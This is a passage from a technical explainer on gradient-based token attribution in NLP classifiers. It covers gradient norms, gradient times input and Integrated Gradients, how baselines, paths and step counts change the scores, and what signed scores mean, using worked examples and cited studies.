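HotFlip, a method for finding word changes that mislead a classifier, uses this estimate with the model's error as the output. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the alternative would be to run the model once for every possible replacement. In the three-word example ("great", "plot", "dull"), replacing "dull" with "great" moves the embedding by (2.5, −0.5) and raises the logit by 5.5. Replacing "dull" with "plot" raises it by 2.6, and replacing "great" with "dull" lowers it by 5.5. These effects differ in size and sign even though the gradient norm is 2.24 at every position. A norm may help a user choose which word to edit, but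 choosing the new word requires the dot product.

### Three factors in a signed score

As the dot product of a token's displacement and its averaged gradient, ḡ, the Integrated Gradients score equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

score = ‖x − x′‖₂ × ‖ḡ‖₂ × cos θ

where x and x′ are now the token's own embedding and its baseline embedding. Both lengths are non-negative, so the sign of the score is the sign of the cosine. The cosine is positive if the displacement points broadly along the averaged gradient, and negative if it points broadly against it.

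The classifier in the three-word example is linear, so the averaged gradient equals the gradient at the text. The factors are:

| Token | Length of displacement | Length of averaged gradient | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.89 | +3.0 |
| plot | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.32 | +0.1 |
| dull | 1.12 | 2.24 | −1.00 | −2.5 |

"Dull" has a cosine of −1 because its embedding, (−1, 0.5), points directly opposite the gradient. "Plot" has a small score mainly because its embedding is close to the baseline.

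A gradient norm corresponds only to the second column of numbers, and it uses the gradient at the text instead of the average gradient. In this example, all three words have a gradient norm of 2.24, so the norm doesn't distinguish "plot" from the other two words or "great" from "dull".

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, also distinguish sensitivity from contribution, and they call contribution "saliency". Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison of attribution methods because absolute values hide whether evidence is positive or negative.

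The tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool shows the effect in a trained classifier. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" changed the prediction from negative to positive, with very high confidence. The signed scores changed substantially, but the gradient norms hardly changed. Similarly, if "great" replaced "dull" in the linear example, the score at that position would go from −2.5 to +3.0 while the norm stayed at 2.24.

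### Why norms differ between tokens

Equal norms also occur in nonlinear models. Any classifier that sums the token embeddings and then processes only the sum has the same gradient for every token, however complicated its later layers are. Shifting any one embedding by δ shifts the sum by δ, so the output changes by the same amount whichever token's embedding is shifted. When the three-word example uses the probability as its output, the gradient at the text is 0.2288 × (2, −1) for each word, with a norm of 0.51, although the words' signed scores still differ.

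Gradient norms differ between tokens only if the network treats positions differently. Most current text classifiers are Transformers, which do this through attention. They combine the tokens' vectors in weighted averages whose weights depend on the text. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derive the exact gradient for a simplified one-layer Transformer in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Every term in a token's gradient contains one of the token's attention weights, so a token that gets almost no attention has a gradient norm close to zero.

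In the simplest case, with a single set of attention weights and a token whose vector is close to the weighted average, the gradient reduces to a × u, where a is the token's attention weight and u is a vector that is the same for all tokens. The norm is a × ‖u‖₂, so it ranks such tokens purely by attention weight. Gradient times input is a × (u · x), which also depends on whether the token's embedding x points along u or against it.

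For example, suppose u is (2, −1) and this approximation holds for "great", "plot" and "dull" with attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their gradient norms are 1.12, 0.22 and 0.89. The norms now correctly separate "plot" from the other two words, but unlike the signed scores (+1.5, +0.01 and −1.0), they still do not show that "great" and "dull" have opposite effects. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their analysis may not carry over to deeper networks, where the relationship between attention and gradients is more complicated.

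They also compare the scores for one text in a sentiment classifier. All of the methods, including the L1 and L2 norms, gave "questionable" a large score, but only gradient times input and LIME marked its contribution as negative. LIME removes random sets of words from the text and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

### Saturation

A gradient norm can also be wrong about the size of a token's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues' example of saturation is the function

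f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from x = 1 onwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient norm is 0, while Integrated Gradients gives the full change of 1.

Gradient norms omit the sign of an effect and can also fail to reflect its size. These are separate problems. The three-word classifier has no saturation, yet its gradient norms still omit the signs. In the saturation example, the input has only a positive effect, so there is no opposing evidence to hide, but the norm doesn't reflect the effect at all.

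Saturation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is f(x₁) + 0.1x₂, with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0. The first input contributes 1 and the second 0.2, but their gradients at these values are 0 and 0.1, so the gradient norm ranks the second input higher. An input that the function ignored would also have a gradient of 0. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, there is no simple way to tell from the gradient whether a token is irrelevant or saturated.

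Saturation can come from the final step that turns a logit into a probability. The classifier from the three-word example gives the text "great" a logit of 3 and "great great" a logit of 6.

| Text | Probability | Gradient norm per word | Gradient times input per word | Integrated Gradients per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.953 | 0.101 | 0.136 | 0.453 |
| great great | 0.998 | 0.0055 | 0.0074 | 0.249 |

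The second "great" makes the prediction more confident but reduces the gradient norm by a factor of about 18. A user comparing norms across texts might conclude that "great" hardly mattered in the text with the more confident prediction. Using the logit as the output instead would give a norm of 2.24 in both texts.

However, this kind of saturation does not affect the ranking of tokens within one text if the classifier has a single logit. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for every token. This explains why the choice between logits and probabilities made little difference to gradient norms and gradient times input in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. The choice did affect Integrated Gradients, because both this factor and the gradients of a real network change along the path, so the average can give different weights to different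 tokens. Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid, because it can affect some tokens and not others.

### One point or a whole path, a norm or a dot product

Gradient-based attribution methods differ in two independent ways. They use the gradient either at one point or along the whole path, and they reduce the result to either a norm or a dot product.

| | Norm (never negative) | Dot product (signed) |
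|---|---|---|
| **Gradient at the text** | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
| **Gradient along the whole path** | Norm of the path-integrated vector | Integrated Gradients |

A token's path-integrated vector is the entry-by-entry product of its displacement and its averaged gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up the entries of this vector. Liu and colleagues instead take the vector's length in the version of Integrated Gradients that they use for comparison. In a related calculation, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline of zeros and takes the L2 norm of the result.

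Applying the four methods to the earlier examples separates the effects of the two choices:

| Method | great | plot | dull | Saturated input (x = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Norm of the path-integrated vector | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +1 |

The sign comes from the dot product, since both methods that use one give "dull" a negative score, with or without an integral. The integral handles saturation. Both methods that use the whole path detect the saturated input, although one of them produces no signs. If the output fell from 1 to 0 along the path instead of rising, Integrated Gradients would give −1, while the norm of the path-integrated vector would still be 1.

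Scores labelled "Integrated Gradients" in a paper may be unsigned, depending on how the researchers reduced each vector to one number. The same is true of gradient times input. For example, Liu and colleagues multiply the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the products, which removes the sign.

Averaging the gradient norms along the path is different from taking the norm of the average gradient. If a token's slope is +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, the average slope is 0, but the average absolute slope is 1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) studies a similar choice for images. Adding up the magnitude of each feature's influence along the path gives a map of sensitivity, while keeping the signs lets opposing influences cancel.

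### Gradient times input

Gradient times input is the simplest signed score. For a linear model, it is each feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people regularly inspect these products to find errors in linear models. For other models, the score estimates how much the output would fall if zeros replaced the token's embedding. HotFlip's replacement formula gives the same estimate when the new embedding is a zero vector and the sign is reversed. The estimate is exact in the three-word example, where replacing "dull" with zeros raises the logit by 2.5.

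Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give identical scores when a model is linear and the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues found a similar case in a very shallow network for classifying film reviews. Each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context, and all the signed methods they tested were equivalent.

In other networks, the two methods can disagree about the sign. Take f(x) = x(3 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 2, so Integrated Gradients gives +2. But the function peaks at 1.5, so its slope at the input is −1, and gradient times input gives −2. The negative sign correctly describes the effect of a small increase in x from 2, but it misleads about the effect of moving from 0 to 2. In one example from the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, gradient times input gave scores opposite to those of the other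 methods. Using the whole path often helps in practice. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients did better than gradient times input in three of four text settings.

Gradient times input has a further problem in transformers, which contain a step called LayerNorm. LayerNorm takes a set of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over these numbers, measures how the output responds to this scaling, so the total is close to zero.

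Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact relationship:

total before LayerNorm = ε / (ε + variance) × total after LayerNorm

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Ali and colleagues show that attention can also prevent the scores from adding up. To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants during the backward pass, then calculate gradient times input as usual.

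Positive and negative scores can cancel, so their total can be near zero even when individual scores are not. But if a network begins by applying LayerNorm to each token's vector separately, scaling any one of these vectors has almost no effect on the output, so gradient times input is close to zero for every token. The gradient norm can still be large, because the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the vector. In that case the norm measures a sensitivity that the signed score does not, so a signed score is not always more informative than a norm.

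### Means and absolute values

The mean of a gradient's entries can be negative, but its sign does not show whether the token raised or lowered the output. In the three-word example, the gradient is (2, −1) for both "great" and "dull", so the mean is +0.5 for both. The mean measures how the output would respond if every entry of the embedding rose by the same amount. Such a change need not correspond to any word in the text, and the calculation does not use the token's own embedding.

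The sign of the mean also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose we reverse the sign of the first entry in every embedding and change the classifier's first weight from 2 to −2. The classifier gives the same output for every text, but the gradient is now (−2, −1), and its mean is −1.5. The L2 norm is still 2.24, and "great", whose embedding is now (−1.5, 0), still has a signed score of +3.0. In Lopardo and colleagues' sentiment example, the mean of the gradient did not mark "questionable" as negative. Bastings and colleagues found that the mean performed very poorly on BERT, a widely used Transformer.

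The word "mean" can refer to calculations with quite different meanings:

| What the mean covers | great | dull | What the sign shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of the gradient | +0.5 | +0.5 | Response to raising every entry equally |
| Absolute entries of the gradient | 1.5 | 1.5 | Nothing, since it is never negative |
| Products of gradient and embedding entries | +1.5 | −1.25 | Estimated direction of the token's effect |

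The mean of the products equals the gradient-times-input score divided by the number of entries, so it has the same sign and ranks the tokens in the same order. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* applies both a mean and an L2 norm to these products, and only the mean can be negative.

Taking the absolute value of an Integrated Gradients score removes the sign, but it does not produce a gradient norm. For "great", "plot" and "dull", the absolute scores are 3.0, 0.1 and 2.5, while the gradient norms are all 2.24. In terms of the three factors, the absolute score is

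|score| = ‖x − x′‖₂ × ‖ḡ‖₂ × |cos θ|

The absolute value of an Integrated Gradients score still depends on the displacement from the baseline, the gradients along the whole path, and the angle between the gradients and the displacement. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes signed and absolute versions of both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but only an absolute version of the plain gradient, because a norm has no sign. Someone who wants to find the tokens with the largest effects in either direction can sort them by absolute Integrated Gradients score and keep the signs for interpretation.

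## How the baseline, path and number of steps change the scores

For the same classifier and text, Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline, the path from the baseline to the text, the number of steps, and whether the explained output is a logit or a probability. Any of these choices can change the size of a token's score, and some can reverse its sign.

### What each baseline stands for

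A black image is a natural baseline for a picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Researchers mostly choose one of five embeddings and repeat it at every position.

| Baseline | What counts as absence | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A vector of length zero | No token has this embedding, so the classifier never met it in training |
| Padding token | The filler after the end of a short text | Its embedding may lie close to some words by accident |
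| Unknown-word token | A word outside the vocabulary | It still signals a rare word, and actual unknown words in the text score zero |
| Mask token | A word hidden from the model | Many models that generate text have no such token |
| Average embedding | A typical token | The average may itself favour a class |

Sundararajan and colleagues defended a baseline of zeros by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), however, reports no discernible pattern in the Integrated Gradients scores for a question-answering model. It suggests that zeros are a poor baseline for word embeddings, but leaves the choice of a better one open.

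Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued for the mask token over padding as the baseline because training does not adjust the padding embedding, which could therefore be very close to some words and far from others. The mask token replaces randomly chosen words during training, so ideally it is equally close to all words. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also preferred the mask token, but they did so because they suspected that training does change the padding embedding.

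Some classifiers, such as the film-review classifier of Denil and colleagues, represent all rare words with one "unknown" embedding. Using that embedding as the baseline gives each of these words a score of zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on them.

A user can also judge a baseline by the model's output on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an output near zero but warned that this is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the score for "elephant" to zero, even though the picture still shows a microscope. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma et al., 2024) used as the baseline the vector for which the model spreads its output most evenly over the classes.

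### How a baseline can reverse a sign

The three-word example used a baseline of zero at every position. Suppose the user replaces it with (0.2, 0.1), perhaps because this is the average embedding in the vocabulary. The weights are still (2, −1).

| Token | Displacement from (0.2, 0.1) | Score | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.3, −0.1) | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| plot | (−0.1, 0) | −0.2 | +0.1 |
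| dull | (−1.2, 0.4) | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Sum | (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | +0.6 |

Replacing the baseline of zeros with three average tokens changes "plot" from weak support for "positive" to weak opposition. Both sets of scores are complete. The text raises the logit by 0.6 from the baseline of zeros but lowers it by 0.3 from the new baseline, where the logit is 0.9. The new scores therefore explain why the text is less positive than three average tokens.

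Each score fell by 0.3, the dot product of the weights and the new baseline embedding. In a linear model, using the same new embedding at every position always shifts all the scores by the same amount. The order of the tokens stays the same, but scores can change sign, most likely those close to zero. The ranking by absolute value can also change, and here "dull" has replaced "great" as the token with the largest absolute score.

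In a nonlinear model, even a large score can change sign when the baseline changes. For the function f(x) = x(3 − x), an input of 2 has a score of +2 from a baseline of 0, but −0.25 from a baseline of 1.5, where the function peaks at 2.25.

### Tests of different baselines

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on BERTAgent, a model built on the RoBERTa Transformer that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit and achievement of goals. The score can be positive or negative, so a sensible baseline is one that scores near zero. The texts, sampled evenly by length from 1 to 64 tokens, were tweets about COVID-19, very short tweets, and sentences from film reviews and from accounts of verbal aggression. Every baseline kept the start, end and padding markers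 unchanged.

The two usual deletion tests measured faithfulness: comprehensiveness (the change in output after removing the highest-scoring words, ideally large) and sufficiency (the change after keeping only those words, ideally small). The choice of baseline made little difference to either score, but the mask token was consistently the worst, by a statistically significant margin. Zeros, padding and the average embedding were about equally good.

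The baselines differed more in the model's output on them, which also depended on the length of the text:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Lowest at most lengths | Slightly larger than for the mask token |
| Mask token | Roughly constant, always above zeros | Smallest |
| Padding | Peaks for short texts, levels off high for long ones | Among the largest |
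| Average embedding | Same pattern as padding, with the highest values | Among the largest |

The padding and average baselines did better than the zero baseline only for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline, which performed well on all the measures.

Sinha Roy and Kundu also found that a baseline's output depends on its length, but their results favoured the mask token. With one token, the output was 1.36 for the mask token and 1.40 for padding. With 25 tokens, the outputs were 0.05 and 0.80, and with 100 tokens they were 0.07 and 1.12. A baseline may therefore be close to neutral for a paragraph but far from neutral for a headline.

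The mask token also did much better than padding as a baseline in Enguehard's deletion tests. He tested three models (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) on three sets of film reviews. Replacing padding with the mask token raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients in all nine combinations, for example from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from reviews.

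These results do not directly contradict the marker study, because Enguehard did not compare the mask token with zeros as a separate baseline, and the two studies used different models and tasks. But the marker study also ranked padding above the mask token, so the best baseline for one classifier may be the worst for another. Users can at least compute the classifier's output on each candidate baseline, at the lengths of the texts they want to explain.

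### Models trained on masked text and models that generate text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that the right baseline depends on how a model was trained. It describes Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. During training, the share of masked tokens varied from none to all, so it learned to treat the mask token as "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no trained equivalent. For them, zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs rather than a sign that information is missing.

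This is a good argument for the mask token as a baseline, but it applies less to the rest of the path, because a vector halfway between the mask token and "tedious" was not a training input. The argument is also weaker for a classifier based on BERT. BERT's pretraining masked only a small share of the tokens in each text, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unlike its training inputs.

Liu and colleagues examined what happens along a path from an all-zero baseline in an autoregressive model. In one example, they asked which words in a description of a person led LLaMA-3.2 to predict "liberal". The gradient norm at the text itself highlighted "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients gave very high scores to the first few tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

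Liu and colleagues then plotted the gradient norms at several points on the path. At about 1% of the way from zeros to the text, almost all the influence was on the earliest tokens, and it fell roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. The gradients were also large in this part of the path, so they dominated the average. Further along the path, the highest values often fell on function words such as "and".

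Paths from zero can give poor token rankings in autoregressive models, but the effect varied between models. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token, using six models and two datasets. The gradient norm of the target logit beat Integrated Gradients in seven of the twelve combinations, with the largest margin for Gemma-3 1B on English passages (a fall of 1.64 against 0.69). Integrated Gradients did better in all four combinations with Qwen2.5 models, and for Gemma-3 4B on translation it gave the best result of any method.

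The experiment also uses the unsigned version of Integrated Gradients, which is based on vector lengths. Large positive and negative entries both add to a vector's length but would partly cancel in a signed score, so the experiment does not show that signed scores are as concentrated on early tokens.

### Why a zero baseline can fail with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the step that undermines gradient times input, can also produce large gradients near a zero baseline. For a vector v whose entries have mean μ and variance σ², it computes

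h(v) = (v − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a small constant. Most models then apply a learned scale and shift, which do not affect the argument. With a baseline of zeros, the point at position α on the path is αv, with mean αμ and variance α²σ². Hence

h(αv) = α(v − μ) / √(α²σ² + ε) = (v − μ) / √(σ² + ε/α²)

Scaling the vector by α has the same effect as dividing ε by α². *Power law graph attention* (2026) states this relation for any positive factor. If ε were zero, α would cancel out of the formula, and every point on the path except the baseline would give the same result. *Layer Normalization* (2016) lists this insensitivity to rescaling among the properties of layer normalization.

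With a small positive ε, the output does change along the path, but nearly all of the change happens near the baseline. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the normalised vector reaches 95% of its final length by α = 0.01, in the first 1% of the path.

Evenly spaced steps mostly miss this region. Suppose the rest of the model is linear, so that the output rises in proportion to the length of the normalised vector. The Riemann sum given earlier then captures these shares of the true change:

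| Steps | Share of the change captured |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 300 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 97% |

Some programs include the baseline as a sampling point, which causes the opposite error. The slope there is so steep that a 50-step sum is more than six times the true change.

*LibraGrad* (2024) proves that for a baseline of zeros and a fixed number of steps, the Integrated Gradients sum through LayerNorm approaches zero as ε approaches zero. With this baseline, each step is a gradient-times-input score up to a constant factor, and LayerNorm brings such scores close to zero. The exact integral is still complete for any positive ε, so the error comes entirely from the finite sum.

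The derivation assumes that LayerNorm acts directly on the interpolated vector and that the model uses nothing else. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word embedding before it applies LayerNorm, so the result depends on what the user interpolates:

- If only the word embedding moves, the vector at position α is the scaled word embedding plus fixed position and segment vectors. Its direction changes along the path, so the change in output is no longer confined to the region next to the baseline.
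- If the whole sum moves from zero, the derivation applies in full.
- If the user interpolates the vectors that come out of this first LayerNorm, the step is no longer on the path, although later layers contain others.

RoBERTa adds position vectors in the same way, which may be why an all-zero baseline caused no serious numerical problem in the marker study. Many autoregressive models normalise the embeddings directly but also carry an unnormalised copy around the normalisation step, so the derivation only partly holds for them. A nonzero baseline generally avoids the problem. For example, moving from a mask embedding to a word embedding changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

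### Paths through real words and paths for one word at a time

On a straight path, the points between the baseline and a word usually match no word at all. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, suggested that gradients at such points may be misleading, and built a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the actual word, their algorithm works towards the baseline as follows:

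1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor, preferring words that need little adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust any entry of the anchor's embedding that does not lie between the word's entry and the baseline's entry, so that no entry overshoots.
4. Use the adjusted vector as a point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

With a padding baseline, this method beat Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, for example, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The evidence that closeness to real words caused the improvement is weaker. The correlation between closeness and the results of one deletion test was only 0.32 on average, and for RoBERTa on long reviews it was strong but in the opposite direction to the one expected.

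Enguehard identified a different problem with the straight path. Because all the words move at once, the halfway point is a sentence made of half-formed words, which may mean something quite different from the original. His sequential method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding while every other word keeps its actual value. Comparing the two methods with both baselines separates the effect of the path from that of the baseline. These are his comprehensiveness results for SST-2:

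| Path | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask token | BERT, padding | BERT, mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretised | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The discretised path performed better than the straight one with a padding baseline but worse with the mask token, where its comprehensiveness was lower in all nine of Enguehard's combinations. The discretised path may therefore have helped mainly by compensating for a poor baseline. The sequential path had higher comprehensiveness than the straight one in seven of the nine combinations with the mask token, and it depended much less on the baseline.

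Sinha Roy and Kundu changed the path and the baseline together. Their method starts from the mask token and looks for a real word near each of several evenly spaced points on the straight line to the input. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for Integrated Gradients. But the 0.248 matches Sanyal and Ren's result with a padding baseline. Enguehard's straight path from the mask token reached 0.445 on the same model and dataset, and it also scored higher than Sinha Roy and Kundu's method in the other five sentiment settings that the two papers share. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it gives no evidence that the new path caused the gain.

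In the sequential method, the scores of a word's embedding entries add up to the classifier's output on the full text minus its output with that word masked. Before the final rescaling, a word's exact score is therefore its leave-one-out score with the mask token as the replacement. Someone who needs only one number per word can calculate it without gradients, by running the classifier once on the full text and once with each word masked.

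Like other leave-one-out scores, these do not add up to the total change in output. The classifier gives the earlier example "great great" a probability of 0.998. Replacing either word with zeros lowers it only to 0.953, so each word gets a score of about 0.045. The two scores add up to 0.09, but the probability rises by almost 0.5 from the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.249.

The sequential method is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Enguehard reports about five days on one graphics processor for 2,000 long reviews with BERT. Using fewer steps reduces the time, and on short sentences, 10 steps per word gave better results than 250 steps of Integrated Gradients with about the same amount of computation. Aghababaei and colleagues found no such advantage on BERTAgent with a zero baseline, except in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about 10 tokens.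 On their shortest texts, the sequential method took 4.7 seconds per text and Integrated Gradients took 0.45.

### Step counts and the completeness gap

The completeness check can show whether the number of steps is large enough. The relative gap is

gap = |sum of scores − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

In the three-word example with the probability as output, four steps left a gap of about 1%. That path is very smooth, and real classifiers usually need more steps.

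Makino and colleagues measured the gap for BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, on two news datasets and SST-2. For 100 texts per combination of model and dataset, they looked for the smallest number of steps that brought the gap within 5%. For the larger BERT model on one of the news datasets, 100 steps were enough for more than 60 texts, and 1,000 were enough for 98. In each of the other combinations, 1,000 steps were enough for 95 to 100 texts. A few texts still had gaps of more than 700% with 5,000 steps.

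The best number of steps varies because the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and changes sharply in a few narrow places, which differ from text to text. With 10 steps, the sum samples the path at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and would miss a spike at 0.15. More steps do not always help, since a finer grid can land on one side of a spike and miss the other. For one text, the gap was largest with 270 steps and smallest with 870. The errors also tended to fall on a few words, which then appeared to make contributions they did not make.

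Makino and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each text, such as by doubling it until the gap settles. The gap can rise again, so it is safer to check that it stays small after another doubling and that individual token scores no longer change much. A small gap does not guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in different tokens can cancel in the sum. The relative gap can also be very large because the text and the baseline have almost the same output, which makes the denominator tiny. The absolute gap is more informative in that case.

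Reducing the gap further brings little benefit once it is reasonably small. Sanyal and Ren varied the number of steps for Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT:

| Steps | Average gap | Change in log-probability after masking the top 20% of words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 |

The deletion result, where lower is better, hardly changes. Aghababaei and colleagues found the same for 50 steps or more, and chose 300 because the gap improved little beyond that. In their study, the mask token had the smallest gap but the worst faithfulness, so the gap is not a good basis for choosing a baseline.

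Adding points to the discretised path takes it through more words, and in Sanyal and Ren's test the gap grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300. Inserting midpoints between the existing points reduces the gap. After one round of this, Sinha Roy and Kundu's median gaps on SST-2 were still about 25%, too large to read the scores as shares of the change in output.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

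Bastings and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients in eight versions, combining two baselines, 100 or 1,000 steps, and a logit or a probability as the output. When the output is a probability, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 where the classifier is undecided and close to zero where it is confident. A probability score therefore depends mostly on the part of the path where the classifier is undecided, while a logit score weights every part equally.

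A token's logit score and probability score can have opposite signs. Suppose that moving a token along its path raises the logit at a constant rate of 1 over the first half and lowers it at a constant rate of 1.5 over the second half. Its logit score is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Suppose also that the other tokens make the classifier confident in the second half, so that p(1 − p) averages 0.24 in the first half and 0.05 in the second. The token's probability score is then 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.75 × 0.05, or about +0.08.

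When each class has its own logit, a token's score for a class's logit can differ in sign from the token's effect on that class's probability, even in a linear model. For example, a token that adds 1 to the "positive" logit and 2 to the "negative" logit has a positive score for the "positive" logit but lowers the probability of "positive".

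## What a positive or negative score means

A positive Integrated Gradients score means that the token raised the output being explained, relative to the chosen baseline and along the chosen path, while a negative score means that the token lowered it. More exactly, the score is the net change in output from moving the token's own embedding along that path. Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, calls this "net signed evidence over the chosen path". A different baseline can reverse the sign, as it did for "plot" in the three-word example.

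In that example, "dull" has a score of −2.5 for the "positive" logit. This score is easy to overinterpret. The following claims are different, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about "dull" | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Its movement from the baseline lowered the logit by 2.5 | The Integrated Gradients score |
| Without it, the logit would be 2.5 higher | Leave-one-out |
| A small further movement in the same direction would lower the logit again | The gradient at the text |
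| Reviews that contain it are mostly negative | Word counts in the data |

In a linear classifier with a baseline of zeros, a token's score, the effect of deleting it and its gradient all indicate the same direction of influence on the output, but in other classifiers they can differ.

The sign can also depend on the layer at which the calculation starts. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* scores the same prompt at several layers of a model. In one hand-picked example, the model correctly answered that "channel" has the same sense in two sentences. "France" had a negative score for this answer in the shallowest layers and a positive score from the middle layers onwards. The scores at each layer add up to the same total, but by the middle layers the vector at the position of "France" also contains information from other words.

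### How the sign depends on the class

When two classes have probabilities that add up to 1, switching the class being explained reverses the sign of every token's score. "Great", which scored +0.728 for the probability of "positive", scores −0.728 for "negative". Scores for two separate logits need not reverse, because a token can raise both logits.

With more than two classes, the probabilities add up to 1 at every point on the path, so their gradients add up to zero. A token's scores computed from these probabilities therefore also add up to zero across the classes, and a token that favours one class must count against at least one other. Scores computed from logits don't have to add up to zero.

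Suppose a linear classifier sorts news headlines into "sports", "business" and "world", and gives all three classes a logit of 0 on the baseline. For the headline "club sells striker", it produces these invented scores:

| Token | Sports | Business | World | Sports − business | Sports − world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| club | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| sells | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
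| striker | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The token "sells" raises the "business" logit four times as much as the "sports" logit, so its positive score in the first column does not mean that it made the model more likely to predict "sports".

Single logits have a more basic problem, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient in any way. Suppose someone alters the headline classifier so that "sells" lowers every logit by 1. The word's scores become −0.5, +1.0 and −0.8, and it now appears to oppose "sports", although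 the classifier gives every headline the same probabilities as before. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the logits of the two classifiers are different functions.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit is meaningless on its own. They argue that logit gradients still tend to look sensible in trained networks because the logits also reflect how typical an input is of each class. In experiments with image classifiers, the gradients became more explanatory when training strengthened this link and less explanatory when training weakened it. So single-logit scores can be useful in practice, but their signs are weak evidence that a token favoured one class over another.

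### Why this class and not that one

Subtracting one logit from another removes anything that the two have in common. The difference also has a clear meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

On the baseline, the odds of "sports" against "business" are even. "Club" multiplies them by e¹, or about 2.7, "striker" multiplies them by 7.4, and "sells" divides them by 4.5. The final odds are about 4.5 to 1 in favour of "sports". When "sports" is compared with "world" instead, "sells" slightly favours "sports", so the sign of its score depends on which class the user chooses for comparison.

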